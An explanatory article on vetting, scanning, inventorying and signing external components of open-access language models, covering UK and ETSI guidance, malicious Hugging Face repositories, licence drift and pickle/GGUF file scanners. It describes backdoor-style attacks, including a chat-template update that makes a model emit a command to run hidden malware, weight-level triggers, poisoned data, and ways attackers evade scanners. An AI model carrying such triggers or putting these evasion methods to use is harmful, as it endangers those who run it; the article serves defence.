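# Vetting, scanning, listing and signing the components of open-access language models

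## What the guidance asks of an open-access provider

An open-access large language model (LLM) is one whose publisher lets anyone download it and run it on their own machines. The download consists mostly of weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The organisation that publishes them, called an open-access LLM provider, usually starts from a model that someone else trained, adds data that other people collected, and uses software that others maintain. A mistake or a deliberate trap in any of those parts can end up in the finished model and reach the machines of everyone who downloads it.

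In January 2025 the UK government published guidance under which an open-access provider agrees criteria for outside components, scans those components, lists them in signed inventories, and does extra scanning if it builds on an existing model. The standards body ETSI repeated the advice in May 2025.

### How an open-access model comes together

A hypothetical small firm wants to publish a language model for contract work. It starts with a foundation model, a general model that another organisation has trained on a very large body of text and that others adapt for more specific uses. The firm picks one with 8 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights) and downloads it from a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people post models and datasets. At two bytes per parameter, the files total about 16 gigabytes.

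Next the firm fine-tunes this base, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset, here 40,000 contract clauses. The training software gives the model part of a clause, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real word more likely.

The firm then uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward. It has 12,000 preference pairs, each with two answers to the same request and a mark for the better one. It also downloads a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. The firm uses the pairs and the reward model to adjust the weights so that the model gives answers that resemble the preferred ones and score well. Other people compiled both the clauses and the pairs. Preference data, reward models, automatic graders and training environments count as reinforcement-learning components when they come from outside.

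Finally, the firm uploads the full set of weights to the hub, along with a 4-bit quantised copy. The copy uses fewer bits per number, which shrinks the model to a little over 4 gigabytes so that it runs on an ordinary laptop.

The firm does not release some of the parts that helped to shape the weights, including the reward model and the 12,000 pairs. A downloader learns about them only if the firm keeps a record and publishes it, which is a large part of the case for inventories.

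A record also has to identify each file exactly. Engineers do this with a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing one bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. The firm can therefore compute the hash of the base model it downloaded and compare it with the hash on the publisher's page. If the two match, the firm has exactly the file the publisher hashed. A match is not evidence that the file was safe to begin with, and an intruder who could alter both the file and the page could make the hashes match.

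### From a UK code to a European standard

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) consulted on a proposed code from 15 May to 9 August 2024, and 80% of respondents endorsed the plan. DSIT published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) on 31 January 2025, with thirteen principles that range from staff training to the disposal of old models. Respondents had also wanted help implementing the Code, according to DSIT's landing page for the documents, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025). DSIT therefore commissioned John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the technology company Kainos, to write the *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which came out with the Code. Officials from DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed each draft of the guide.

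Principle 7 of the Code is "Secure your supply chain". Its first provision, a single sentence, requires developers and operators to follow "secure software supply chain processes" and does not mention scanners, inventories or signatures. The other provisions under that heading cover re-running evaluations on released models, warning users before an update, and poorly documented components, which an organisation must justify using and assess for risk. A few provisions elsewhere also apply directly to the contract firm. DSIT requires a risk assessment and due diligence for any external component. It also requires developers to release hashes for the model components they make available and to document where public training data came from, because poisoned data (material planted to change what the trained model does) will probably be discovered after training, "if at all".

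DSIT meant the Code to become an international standard, and ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, took it up quickly. ETSI's technical specification *TS 104 223* (2025) carried over the thirteen principles in April 2025, and its technical report TR 104 128, *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), carried over the implementation guide in May. The principles then became a full European Standard, EN 304 223, titled *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards organisations voted to approve it, according to Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*. It was adopted on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own.

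This promotion changed almost nothing for the supply chain. The six provisions in clause 5.2.3 of the European Standard match the April specification word for word. The only difference is in the references at the head of the clause. In April ETSI classed the NCSC's guidelines on secure AI development as a normative reference, which a reader needs to apply a standard. In December ETSI moved them to a list of works that "are not required for conformance". That list also includes the best-known official reference on the software bill of materials (SBOM), a page by CISA, the US cyber security agency. An SBOM is a machine-readable list of the software parts in a product.

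ETSI planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on how to assess whether a system meets the standard. In January 2026 the public-sector news service Wired-Gov described it as still in development and said the UK Code would "soon be updated" to align with ETSI's text. Neither the document nor the update seems to have been published by December 2026. The latest evidence on the UK side is from 19 May 2026, when DSIT still listed 31 January 2025 as the landing page's only publication date. The missing assessment document matters more to a provider than the missing update, because the supply-chain provisions are already worded the same in both texts. Sotiropoulos deliberately left out how to verify conformity, because standards bodies have their own process for that. Until TS 104 216 is published, a firm that claims to meet the standard is largely assessing itself.

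### What "shall" means when nobody has to comply

The Code is voluntary, but DSIT uses the vocabulary of standards bodies, in which "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, and "may" something that an organisation is able to do. A firm that skips a "shall" breaks no law by doing so, but it can't truthfully say that it meets the Code. Under one provision, an organisation that works with an external provider "shall" carry out due diligence and "should" make sure that the provider follows the Code too. The contract firm takes its reward model from a hub and may know the maker only by a username, so it can carry out due diligence but perhaps can't make sure that the maker follows the Code.

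The European Standard does not change this by itself. EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the entry for the Estonian national version, lists "None" under directives or regulations. Customers could still make the standard binding by writing it into a contract. The UK is pursuing binding law separately. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that an amendment dated 19 October 2026 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill covers AI cyber incidents, with secondary legislation to follow.

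The instruction to open-access providers carries even less weight, because it appears only in the implementation guide and ETSI's technical report, neither of which sets requirements. In the report's note on wording, ETSI defines "should", "may" and "can" but not "shall". Sotiropoulos presents his measures as examples and allows that other solutions can meet the same provisions. Strictly, then, the contract firm is required to follow secure supply-chain processes, and signed inventories are one suggested way to do so. Under the same provision, both documents also suggest regularly scanning outside components for faults and agreeing on times for repairing them.

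DSIT counts anyone responsible for "creating or adapting" a model as a Developer, so fine-tuning is enough to bring the contract firm within the Code's scope. A law office that downloads the finished model and runs it is a System Operator. But DSIT did not design the Code for academics who build systems purely for research, and it considers vendors who offer models without developing or deploying them unlikely to be in scope. A hub that only hosts other people's files looks like such a vendor, although DSIT does not name hubs. Preference data and reward models may well come from a research group. The firm can therefore receive components from people who never considered the Code, and it has to do the checks they did not do.

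### Four scenarios and their instructions

Sotiropoulos works through each provision for four imaginary organisations. In Chatbot App, an organisation builds a chatbot on someone else's model, which it reaches through an API (an interface over which programs send requests). In ML Fraud Detection (ML stands for machine learning), a mid-size software company trains an open-access classification model further and hosts the result. The LLM Provider, listed as LLM Platform in the guide's tables, is a technology company that develops its own model for text, audio and images and sells access to it.

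The fourth scenario, Open-Access LLM, is about small organisations. Its first case, a model for legal and contract negotiation that is released openly and earns income through support agreements, is very similar to the contract firm. The other two cases are a law firm that uses an open-access model on confidential casework and a rural organisation that offers farmers advice. These two are at least partly users of a model, so the scenario covers both organisations that publish models and organisations that use them. The supply-chain instructions make most sense for those that publish.

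Under the first provision of Principle 7 there are three measures, with an instruction for each scenario:

| Scenario | Source and record of parts | Faults in outside parts | Formal supply-chain framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot App | Developer standards and SBOMs, with periodic audits | Automated scans of libraries; patches to a deadline | NCSC guidance, for judging the model's provider |
| ML Fraud Detection | As for the chatbot, plus an in-house ML-BOM that a script checks | As for the chatbot, plus scans of model files | As for the chatbot, plus checks on bought-in datasets |
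| LLM Provider | As for fraud detection, plus datasets and auxiliary models | As for fraud detection | As for fraud detection, plus the standard ISO 28000:2022 |
| Open-Access LLM | Criteria and a workflow; signed SBOMs and ML BOMs | As for fraud detection, plus LLM scanners when fine-tuning; own deadlines | Not applicable to small organisations |

On sources and records, Sotiropoulos first writes, "Agree on the criteria and workflow to manage external components, datasets, and models". The items he lists are the foundation model (if there is one), reinforcement learning (RL), and embeddings, which are strings of numbers that represent the meaning of a text so that software can search and compare it. He then writes, "Use scanning tools and scripts to create signed SBOMs and ML BOMs". The aim is to produce machine-readable lists. An ML BOM, or machine-learning bill of materials, lists models,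 datasets and training settings, just as an SBOM lists software. A signature is a cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key or identity vouched for particular bytes.

"Scanning" in that sentence means finding out which parts are present so that they can be listed, while in the next measure it means looking for something wrong. For that next measure, Sotiropoulos refers the open-access provider to the fraud-detection scenario, which in turn refers to the chatbot scenario. A small firm that follows these references has a good deal of work to do. It regularly scans its software libraries for known vulnerabilities, scans model files, and tests for serialisation attacks, in which somebody hides harmful code in a model file so that the code runs when software loads the file. The only addition specific to this scenario is "open-source or commercial LLM scanners" for a provider that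 fine-tunes a foundation model, which ETSI reworded in its own version. An LLM scanner tests how a language model behaves, or examines its weights, for signs of weakness or tampering.

The third measure is to adopt a formal supply-chain framework. Sotiropoulos calls this "not applicable to small organisations", which can consult the standards and the NCSC's guidance instead. The exemption is sensible, since a management standard such as ISO 28000 requires a management structure that a small organisation may lack. It is odd, though, that the open-access line is the only one of the four to specify signed inventories, because this organisation is probably the least equipped of the four to make them. In the general text above it, Sotiropoulos describes bills of materials for AI as "an emerging field", and the tools for producing them were still being developed in January 2025. For the time being,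 he recommends relying on machine-learning operations (the routines by which a team tracks and deploys its models) and on checksums, which do the same job as hashes.

There is still a reason to be strict with open-access providers, although Sotiropoulos does not state it. They can't control the copies of a model that other people have downloaded. A company that sells access through an API keeps the model on its own machines, so if something is wrong it can limit requests, watch for strange use or switch the model off. Sotiropoulos marks rate limits and API gateways "not applicable" for the open-access model, and for behavioural monitoring its provider can only give customers guidelines. An open-access provider therefore has to complete checks before the upload that a hosted service could spread over the life of a product, or else rely on strangers reading a notice afterwards.

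Principle 7 also covers poorly documented components and updates. For the first, Sotiropoulos gives the example of an open-access provider using a content-filtering library with thin documentation. The provider justifies the choice with accuracy benchmarks in the project's wiki, adds a second layer of filtering, and mentions the library in the readme so that customers know about it. The contract firm could do the same for its reward model if the maker had published little about how the model was trained. For updates, the provider posts a notice in the changelog and on a mailing list.

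### Three meanings of "tiered"

People who discuss controls of this kind often call them tiered, and the word can mean different things.

"Tier" can refer to the kind of developer, which depends on who the organisation is and how it offers its model. The four scenarios are tiers in this sense, and so is the exemption of small organisations from formal frameworks. The contract firm belongs to the open-access scenario whichever components it uses.

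It can also refer to the severity of a fault. Sotiropoulos has the open-access provider focus on patching critical and high faults and triage the medium and low ones. The provider sets its own time limits, whereas the chatbot scenario has fixed deadlines. A severity tier belongs to a particular defect, so it applies only after somebody has found that defect.

The remaining meaning is the risk of the component, where the amount of checking depends on the harm a part could do. This goes beyond the guide, though Sotiropoulos comes close in places. He makes the meaning of "regularly" depend on risk, from continuous checks down to annual ones. The provision on poorly documented parts also comes close, since it requires a justification and a separate risk assessment for them, but it applies according to how well a part is documented or secured rather than how much harm it could do. A foundation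 model with an excellent model card (the descriptive page that accompanies a model) can still do far more damage than an untidy text file of test questions. The text file might mislead the firm about how good its model is, but it cannot change the weights and, as plain text, has no code to run.

The contract firm uses at least five kinds of outside parts: the 8-billion-parameter base, the 40,000 clauses, the 12,000 preference pairs, the reward model and the software libraries. Sotiropoulos notes that an SBOM covers libraries and system components "but not models or datasets", so an ordinary software inventory would omit four of the five. The guide doesn't specify which parts to examine first or how closely. The firm has only a few people and two sets of files to publish, so it can't examine everything to the same depth and will have to work out a component tier for each part itself.

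## Criteria and workflow for accepting external components

An acceptance criterion is a test that a part passes or fails before anyone uses it. "Comes from a reputable publisher" is too vague, because two people in the same firm could disagree about the same reward model. "The publisher's own website links to this account" works better, since anyone who checks will get the same answer. The UK guide tells an open-access provider to agree criteria but doesn't specify them, so the contract firm has to write its own.

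The firm needs to vet each file, even from an approved source, because the same source can host both safe and unsafe files. Almost any firm would approve Hugging Face as a source. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", meaning that somebody had removed their safeguards. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends trusted sources as a simple and effective way to reduce risk, but warns that some risk remains and tells organisations to treat everything from the web as untrusted. The firm's criteria should therefore cover the component's publisher, exact version, licence, file format, documentation and known history.

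### Who published the files

In May 2026 a Hugging Face account named Open-OSS offered what looked like Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that finds and removes personal information in text. HiddenLayer (2026) reported in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* that the account had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added a program that fetched data-stealing malware on Windows machines. The fake reached the top of the hub's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, called those numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated" (quoted by longform.social). A firm that relied on the model card or popularity would have accepted the fake, which it would have avoided by following the link from OpenAI's own website.

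*Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian news site SecurityLab, describes a similar campaign that the security company Pluto Security uncovered in October 2026. Pluto traced 31 malicious repositories to seven accounts. The attackers passed them off as small test versions of Qwen2, Alibaba's family of open models, hoping to catch people who run models on servers with graphics cards. The most popular repository, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained only a script that installed a cryptocurrency miner. It had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, but Pluto cautions that this is not the number of infected servers, and it estimates that the attackers' main wallet received only about $5,000. Hugging Face removed the accounts behind the first wave, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

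The contract firm could easily have wanted a tiny Qwen2 to test its training scripts before it paid for a long run on the real base model. A check on the publisher would have stopped the miner, because Alibaba's team releases Qwen models from its own account. A rule on file format would also have stopped it, because the miner could start only if the user switched on trust_remote_code, a setting that lets Python code supplied with a model run while the model loads. The other criteria would have helped little, because the firm could have recorded the exact version and still run the miner, an attacker can copy documentation from the real model, and a new account has no bad history to find. The hub's automatic scanners didn't help either, because they looked for known malware and risky file types and didn't detect what the Python code did.

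Checking file size is a simple extra test. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes an earlier fake Qwen2 that consisted of one 10.2-kilobyte file. At two bytes per parameter, that file could hold about 5,000 parameters, far too few for a real Qwen2 model. The repository had been up for three days, and every scanner on the hub had either returned "No issue" or not yet run.

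### Which version, and why a name is not enough

A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, and other people can sometimes take over the account name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this model namespace reuse. After an owner deletes an account, someone else can register the abandoned name, recreate the old path and upload a different model there. Any program that fetches the model by name then gets the new one. Transferring a model to another account can open the same gap. The hub normally redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so nothing breaks and users have no reason to check. SC Media explains that the redirect stops once someone else registers the old account name and uploads a model under the same model name.

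Google's Vertex AI let customers deploy Hugging Face models directly from a catalogue. SecurityWeek reports that one entry still counted as verified although the original project was gone. Researchers at Unit 42 registered the old account name and uploaded a model with a reverse shell, a program that connects back to the attacker and accepts commands. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the machine that hosted it. They also demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Google's verified label evidently applied to the name in the catalogue rather than to a set of files that someone had examined.

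The remedy is to request an exact version of the model, which engineers call pinning. A Hugging Face model is a repository managed with Git, a program that records each saved state of a set of files as a commit and computes a hash for it from the files and the history before it. Most programs request the branch called "main" by default and get whichever commit is newest at the time. A program that requests a commit hash gets that exact state or an error. If an impostor takes over an account name, the download fails because the impostor's repository has no commit with the old hash. If the impostor uploads a copy of the original history, the hash exists again but leads to the original files.

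Pinning a library to one version does not ensure that the version is good. The pinned library also receives no security fixes until somebody changes the pin.

### Licences that change on the way down

The contract firm can't give its users rights that it never received. Suppose it builds on a fine-tuned model labelled Apache 2.0, a licence that allows almost any use as long as certain notices stay attached. If that model descends from Google's Gemma, the label is probably wrong, because the Gemma licence prohibits some uses and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to include the Gemma agreement. The firm would then repeat the mistake in its own release.

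In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million Hugging Face models and found that the model's licence differed from its parent's in 14.98% of 320,065 parent–child links, or roughly 48,000 cases. Most changes were from restrictive or commercial terms to looser ones, and the Gemma licence most often changed to Apache 2.0 or MIT, both permissive licences. Some of these changes are lawful, since a permissive licence may let a developer choose other terms for a derivative.

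In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) tested whether licences were compatible along lines of descent. They examined 317,133 language models and classed 34.8% of the licence patterns as incompatible. The most common fault was a commercial licence on a model whose ancestor prohibited commercial use. Since 188,976 of the models declared no licence, they trained a classifier to predict the missing labels, and the share rose to 36.8%. The second figure is an estimate, because the classifier got 78.6% of licences right in cross-validation. Neither percentage is comparable with Laufer's, which is a share of individual links.

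*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the strictest test and found the highest rate of license conflicts, 52% of 68,778 chains that connect software, models and datasets. It counted differences between MIT and Apache 2.0 as conflicts, although developers routinely combine the two. Wang, Chen and colleagues reported 60 problems to the projects concerned, and developers had confirmed 11 when the paper appeared. The evidence on base models is limited, because the published shares for that step are all multiples of 1/49, which suggests a total of only 49 conflicts.

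The firm's 40,000 clauses carry a similar risk. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Where every stage declared a licence, only 65.4% of licence categories carried over from dataset to model. Share-alike terms, which require derivatives to keep the same licence, reached the application in 4.7% of cases, compared with 95.1% for permissive terms. One widely used model labelled Apache 2.0 lists 21 training datasets, of which nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms. The study could cover only models that declare their training data, about 7.1% of those on Hugging Face, and it compared labels rather than legal texts.

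Some of these lost terms may be unenforceable. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that copyright requires human authorship, so model weights may not qualify for it, and that no court has settled the question. A small firm would still be unwise to risk being the first to test this in court, particularly when its product is for lawyers. It can usually avoid the problem by choosing a different base model, because 61.4% of the top 500 models in the same paper have permissive licences. The firm should then apply its criterion to every ancestor of the chosen model and to the original source of each dataset. It should also keep a copy of each licence as it stood on the day of acceptance.

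### Format, documentation and history

The format criterion is that a file should hold numbers or text and no instructions for the computer to run. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends such formats wherever possible and says they rarely have significant disadvantages. The firm also has to consider the software that opens the file. In June 2026 Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for loading models, that let an attacker put a harmful instruction in a model's configuration file. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), the instruction ran during an ordinary load even with trust_remote_code switched off. A firm with an old copy of the library could therefore run an attacker's code even if the file met the format criterion.

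For documentation, the firm can require a model card that names the base model, training data and known limitations, or, for a dataset, a description of who collected it, from where and how. Reviewers can check this quickly if the criterion lists the exact items, but checking only that a card exists is nearly useless.

Known history covers published vulnerabilities, earlier withdrawals, changes of owner and the age of the account. A bad record is a good reason to reject a part, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a new part is safe. On 24 November 2026 a new account published a fake Llama model whose files stole passwords and keys. Five hours later the same account returned under another name with a second "model" that contained no weights, and the hub gave no warning, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). A minimum age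 would have excluded both, so the firm might refuse anything less than a month old unless it comes from a publisher it has already verified. This rule would also delay its use of work by honest newcomers, but that seems tolerable for a firm that releases a model perhaps twice a year.

### From the request to the internal copy

Criteria work only if nobody can skip them, so the firm needs a fixed workflow. An engineer who wants the reward model sends a short request with the address, the commit hash and the purpose. Someone downloads the files to a quarantine machine, which holds no passwords or client documents and can't reach the rest of the firm's network. There they check the files against the criteria and scan them for harmful code or, for a dataset, signs of poisoned data.

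A named person then decides whether to accept the component. In a company of four or five people, this might be someone who didn't request it, because the engineer who did has a deadline and a reason to be lenient. Naming the person also matters if a fault is found after release, because somebody needs to know what the firm checked and why it was satisfied.

After approval, the firm copies the files from the quarantine machine to its own storage and records their SHA-256 hashes. It does not download them again from the hub, because the files there could have changed since the first download. Training jobs load parts only from the internal copy, which protects the firm if the publisher deletes the original or a stranger takes over the publisher's account. Storage for a 16-gigabyte base model costs very little. The firm then records the part, its version, the evidence and the decision in its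 inventory.

Every update goes through the same steps, because an update can activate malware that lay unused in an earlier version. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub, which found five malicious ones with 2,428 downloads between them. Two came from an account called Mir2k, which had attached a Windows remote-control program to the end of the model file, in a part that the software running the model never reads. At first nothing started that program. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), Mir2k updated the chat template, a small script in the file that formats each prompt, on 26 November 2026. From then on, the model began every reply with a command that would unpack and run the hidden program.

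A firm that had accepted the model in early November and let its software fetch the latest version would have received the trigger without making a new decision. Pinning the version would have kept the trigger out, but the hidden program would still have been in the firm's internal copy and might have gone out with the firm's own release. The first inspection therefore matters as much as the later ones. Security patches for libraries need a quicker review, perhaps a same-day check of the publisher, version and list of changes, because a delay leaves the firm exposed to a flaw that attackers already know about.

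The Australian Cyber Security Centre published its guidance in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. Agencies from seven other countries co-signed it, including the US National Security Agency and the UK's NCSC. The guidance gives more detail than the UK documents on some of these steps. It recommends that organisations maintain a registry of approved model versions, test each new version before use, and keep outside data on isolated systems until tests establish "a base level of security".

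The Australian agency writes for government, infrastructure and large organisations that buy or build AI systems, and it doesn't discuss a small publisher's duties to the people who download its model. Its guidance also doesn't cover licences, which is understandable in a document about cyber security but leaves a gap for a firm that redistributes external components. Sotiropoulos addresses small publishers directly but doesn't specify most of the workflow. Both leave each organisation to decide how thoroughly to check components, based on its assessment of risk.

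### Sorting components into tiers

The contract firm can make that assessment by asking whether each part can run code on the firm's machines and whether it can change the weights that the firm publishes. A part that can do both deserves the most attention. The grid below places some typical parts as an illustration, and does not come from the UK guide or any standard.

| | Can change the published weights | Cannot change them |
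|---|---|---|
| Can run code | Training environment; training library; base or reward model that needs its own Python code | Library on a separate machine, such as one that runs the firm's website |
| Cannot run code | Base or reward model in a numbers-only format; plain-text dataset | Plain-text test set |

A training environment runs code that sets tasks for the model and scores its attempts, and those scores shape the weights. A training library also runs code, which calculates the weights. A reward model with a hidden preference could pass it on to the firm's own model during training. A plain-text test set can't alter the weights, but it may affect which of two finished versions the firm chooses. If the test questions get into the training data, they count as a dataset and belong in the left-hand column.

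The two questions are less independent than they look in the grid. Any program that runs on the training machine could overwrite the weights stored there, even a library that only draws charts. A library belongs in the right-hand column only if the firm keeps it off that machine, so a small firm can lower a part's tier by isolating it. A part's tier can also rise without warning. Because of the flaw of June 2026, every model that Transformers users loaded belonged in the top row until they installed a fix, even if the model was in a numbers-only format.

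For parts in the top left box, the firm might read any code that comes with the part, run it first without a network connection, and have a second person review the decision. For the bottom right box, a check of the publisher, version and licence is probably enough. In the other two boxes, a website library needs the usual search for known vulnerabilities, while a base model or dataset needs tests of what the finished model has learned. The grid measures possible harm but not how easy a part is to inspect. The base model and the 40,000 clauses are in the same box, although a lawyer can read a few hundred clauses in an afternoon and nobody can read the model's 8 billion numbers.

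### Using a poorly documented part

The contract firm's reward model would probably fail the documentation criterion. To use it, the firm would then need the DSIT Code's exception, which requires the firm to justify using the model, assess the risks and tell users about it.

The best reason to let a small firm use this exception is that thin documentation is normal. Laufer and colleagues found that only 67% of models on Hugging Face had a model card. When a parent model and its derivative both had cards, the parent's was about twice as long on average, and roughly 30% of derivative models had cards whose wording suggests they were generated automatically. A firm that rejected every poorly documented component would be left with the products of a few large companies, or its staff would quietly stop applying the criterion. The exception at least requires the firm to write down what it doesn't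 know, and its users can read that record.

However, a small firm can't easily assess a component when the information it needs is missing. It can justify using the reward model on grounds of quality by showing that its own model writes better contracts with it than without it, but this test wouldn't reveal a hidden preference that appears only in rare cases. Disclosure also has limits, because a warning on the firm's model card reaches people who download from the firm but may not reach anyone else if those people publish derivatives with shorter cards.

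On balance, an exception for components with missing documentation seems worth having if the firm sets its limits in advance. It should excuse only missing documentation, so an unverified publisher, an unpinned version or an unclear licence is still a reason to refuse a component. The firm should not use the exception for a component that can both run code and change the weights. It would also be hard to justify for a base model, because well-documented alternatives exist and the base model supplies nearly everything in the finished product. The exception is defensible for the reward model. The firm's model card could name the reward model and its commit hash, state that its maker has not published the training data, and report how the firm's results changed when it trained without the reward model.

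## Scanning model files for harmful code

The contract firm receives its reward model as a folder of files from a stranger. Before loading the model, the firm needs to know whether opening any of the files would start a program. A file scanner looks for such programs without running them. How hard this is depends mostly on the file format the maker used.

### How a model file can hold a program

A model in a computer's memory is a Python object made up of numbers, layers, settings and functions attached to one another. Saving the model requires a way to rebuild all of this later. Pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, stores a list of instructions for doing so. Software that opens the file follows these instructions one by one to create a copy of the original object.

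Most of the file's instructions only put numbers and text in place. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies the ones that can do harm. Some fetch a function by name from any Python library on the machine, some call that function with values stored in the file, and some change objects that already exist. The function might simply assemble a table of weights, but in a malicious file it might run operating system commands while the model is still loading.

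Pickle is still common, although its danger is well known. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories that were created between July 2025 and June 2026 and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing no instructions. The file starts with a header that gives the name, shape and position of each tensor (a table of numbers), and the numbers follow. The standard loader rejects a file if the tensors listed in the header don't exactly fill the rest of the file, so data appended to the end will stop it from loading.

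GGUF is the usual format for models that run on ordinary computers, and the firm would probably use it for its 4-bit copy. According to Düzgün, a GGUF file contains a header, a table of metadata, a list of tensors, padding and the weights, in that order. The metadata usually includes the chat template, a short program in a language called Jinja2. Programs that run GGUF models, such as llama.cpp, execute the template in a restricted engine with no access to Python, so the template can't easily take over the machine. But it can add text hidden from the user to the conversation. Models in safetensors or pickle format have the same kind of template in a separate file.

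A format without instructions can still be dangerous if the software that reads it has a bug. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes such a bug in llama.cpp's GGUF reader, with a severity score of 8.9 out of 10. A calculation in the reader could overflow, producing a result too large for the space set aside for it. The program could then read or write memory outside the area it had reserved. The developers have fixed the bug, but old copies of llama.cpp still have it.

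A repository can also contain ordinary Python files. Researchers who invent a new model design often publish its code next to the weights because the standard library doesn't support it yet. An entry called auto_map in the model's configuration file tells the loader which Python files to use. The loader should run them only if the user has switched on trust_remote_code, and it runs them before it reads any weights. A repository can therefore contain harmful code that runs during loading even if its weights are stored in safetensors.

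### What a file scanner does

A scanner first identifies each file's format, preferably from its opening bytes, because the file extension can be wrong or ambiguous. It then unpacks any archive. A PyTorch model, for example, is usually a zip archive with a pickle inside.

A scanner reads a pickle file's instructions one at a time and notes which functions they would fetch, without fetching them. It then checks the names against a denylist of functions known to be dangerous, raising an alarm at any match, or an allowlist of functions known to be safe, raising an alarm at anything else. ModelScan uses a denylist, Fickling uses an allowlist, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploads, combines the two.

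Some scanners also check a file's structure. For a GGUF file, a scanner can work out from the header where the last tensor ends and compare that position with the file's length. Scanners can also look for programs inside model files and for configuration entries that point to Python code. They then produce a report or a simple label such as "unsafe".

The main weakness of this method is that a function's name doesn't show why it is being used. Python's getattr function looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can use it, but harmless image-recognition models in the YOLO family also use it to rebuild themselves. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand the 21 pickle files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used getattr.

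Attackers can evade a scanner that relies on a list of forbidden functions by choosing an unlisted function that has the same effect. They can also package a pickle so that the machine-learning library can open it but the scanner can't, or make the dangerous function's name appear only during loading. Since several scanners are free to download, an attacker can keep adjusting a file until it passes them all.

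A file scanner can't detect harmful behavior that comes from a model's weights. For example, a model that recommends unfair contract terms whenever a certain company's name appears has no harmful code for the scanner to find. Testing for that behavior requires an LLM scanner.

### How often scanners are wrong

Two research groups published comparisons in late 2026, and both used a collection of 336 files from an earlier project called PickleBall. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, counted 84 of the files as malicious and 252 as harmless, and got these results:

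| Tool | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless files flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 2 | 91 |
| PickleScan | 5 | 16 |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 |
| Fickling | 82 | 252 |
| ModelShield | 37 | 0 |

ModelShield, Ali and Case's own tool, is the only one that runs the model and monitors what happens. Of the others, ModelAudit missed the fewest malicious files but flagged more than a third of the harmless ones.

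Qin and colleagues added 715 files to the collection, most of them real models for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result. PickleScan's false-alarm rate rose from 6.3% in the table to 28.7%, probably because the added files were more varied. They reported that PickleScan missed none of the malicious files, but they calculated error rates only for files that a scanner could read. PickleScan couldn't read any of the seven malicious samples whose packaging was designed to defeat scanners. Excluding unreadable files also lowers ModelScan's reported miss rate. It passed seven malicious files as safe, or 8.4% of those it could read, but it failed to read about nine more, so it missed roughly 17% of all 92. A small firm would be safer treating any file that a scanner can't read as potentially malicious.

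Ali and Case found that Fickling caught 2 of the 84 malicious files, whereas Qin and colleagues found that it missed only 1.2% of those it could read. Both groups tested nearly all the same malicious files, so the difference must come from Fickling's version or settings, or from how each group interpreted its output. Both found that Fickling flagged practically every harmless file, so its warnings are of little use in the default configuration.

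DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, is designed to assess what a function is for. It follows the pickle's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, keeps the steps that matter, and uses a language model to check whether they look like normal loading. It caught all 92 malicious files and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. It took about four seconds per file, compared with a fraction of a second for the older tools. However, its accuracy depended heavily on the language model. DITTO missed 24 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano but made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. An attacker could also write text into the pickle to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood one such attempt, which is only weak evidence that it would withstand others.

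Test collections contain a far higher proportion of malicious files than a hub does, so Ali and Case also ran four static scanners, which don't execute the model, on 10,000 real models. Between them, the scanners flagged 565 models, of which eight were malicious, or about 70 false alarms for each malicious model.

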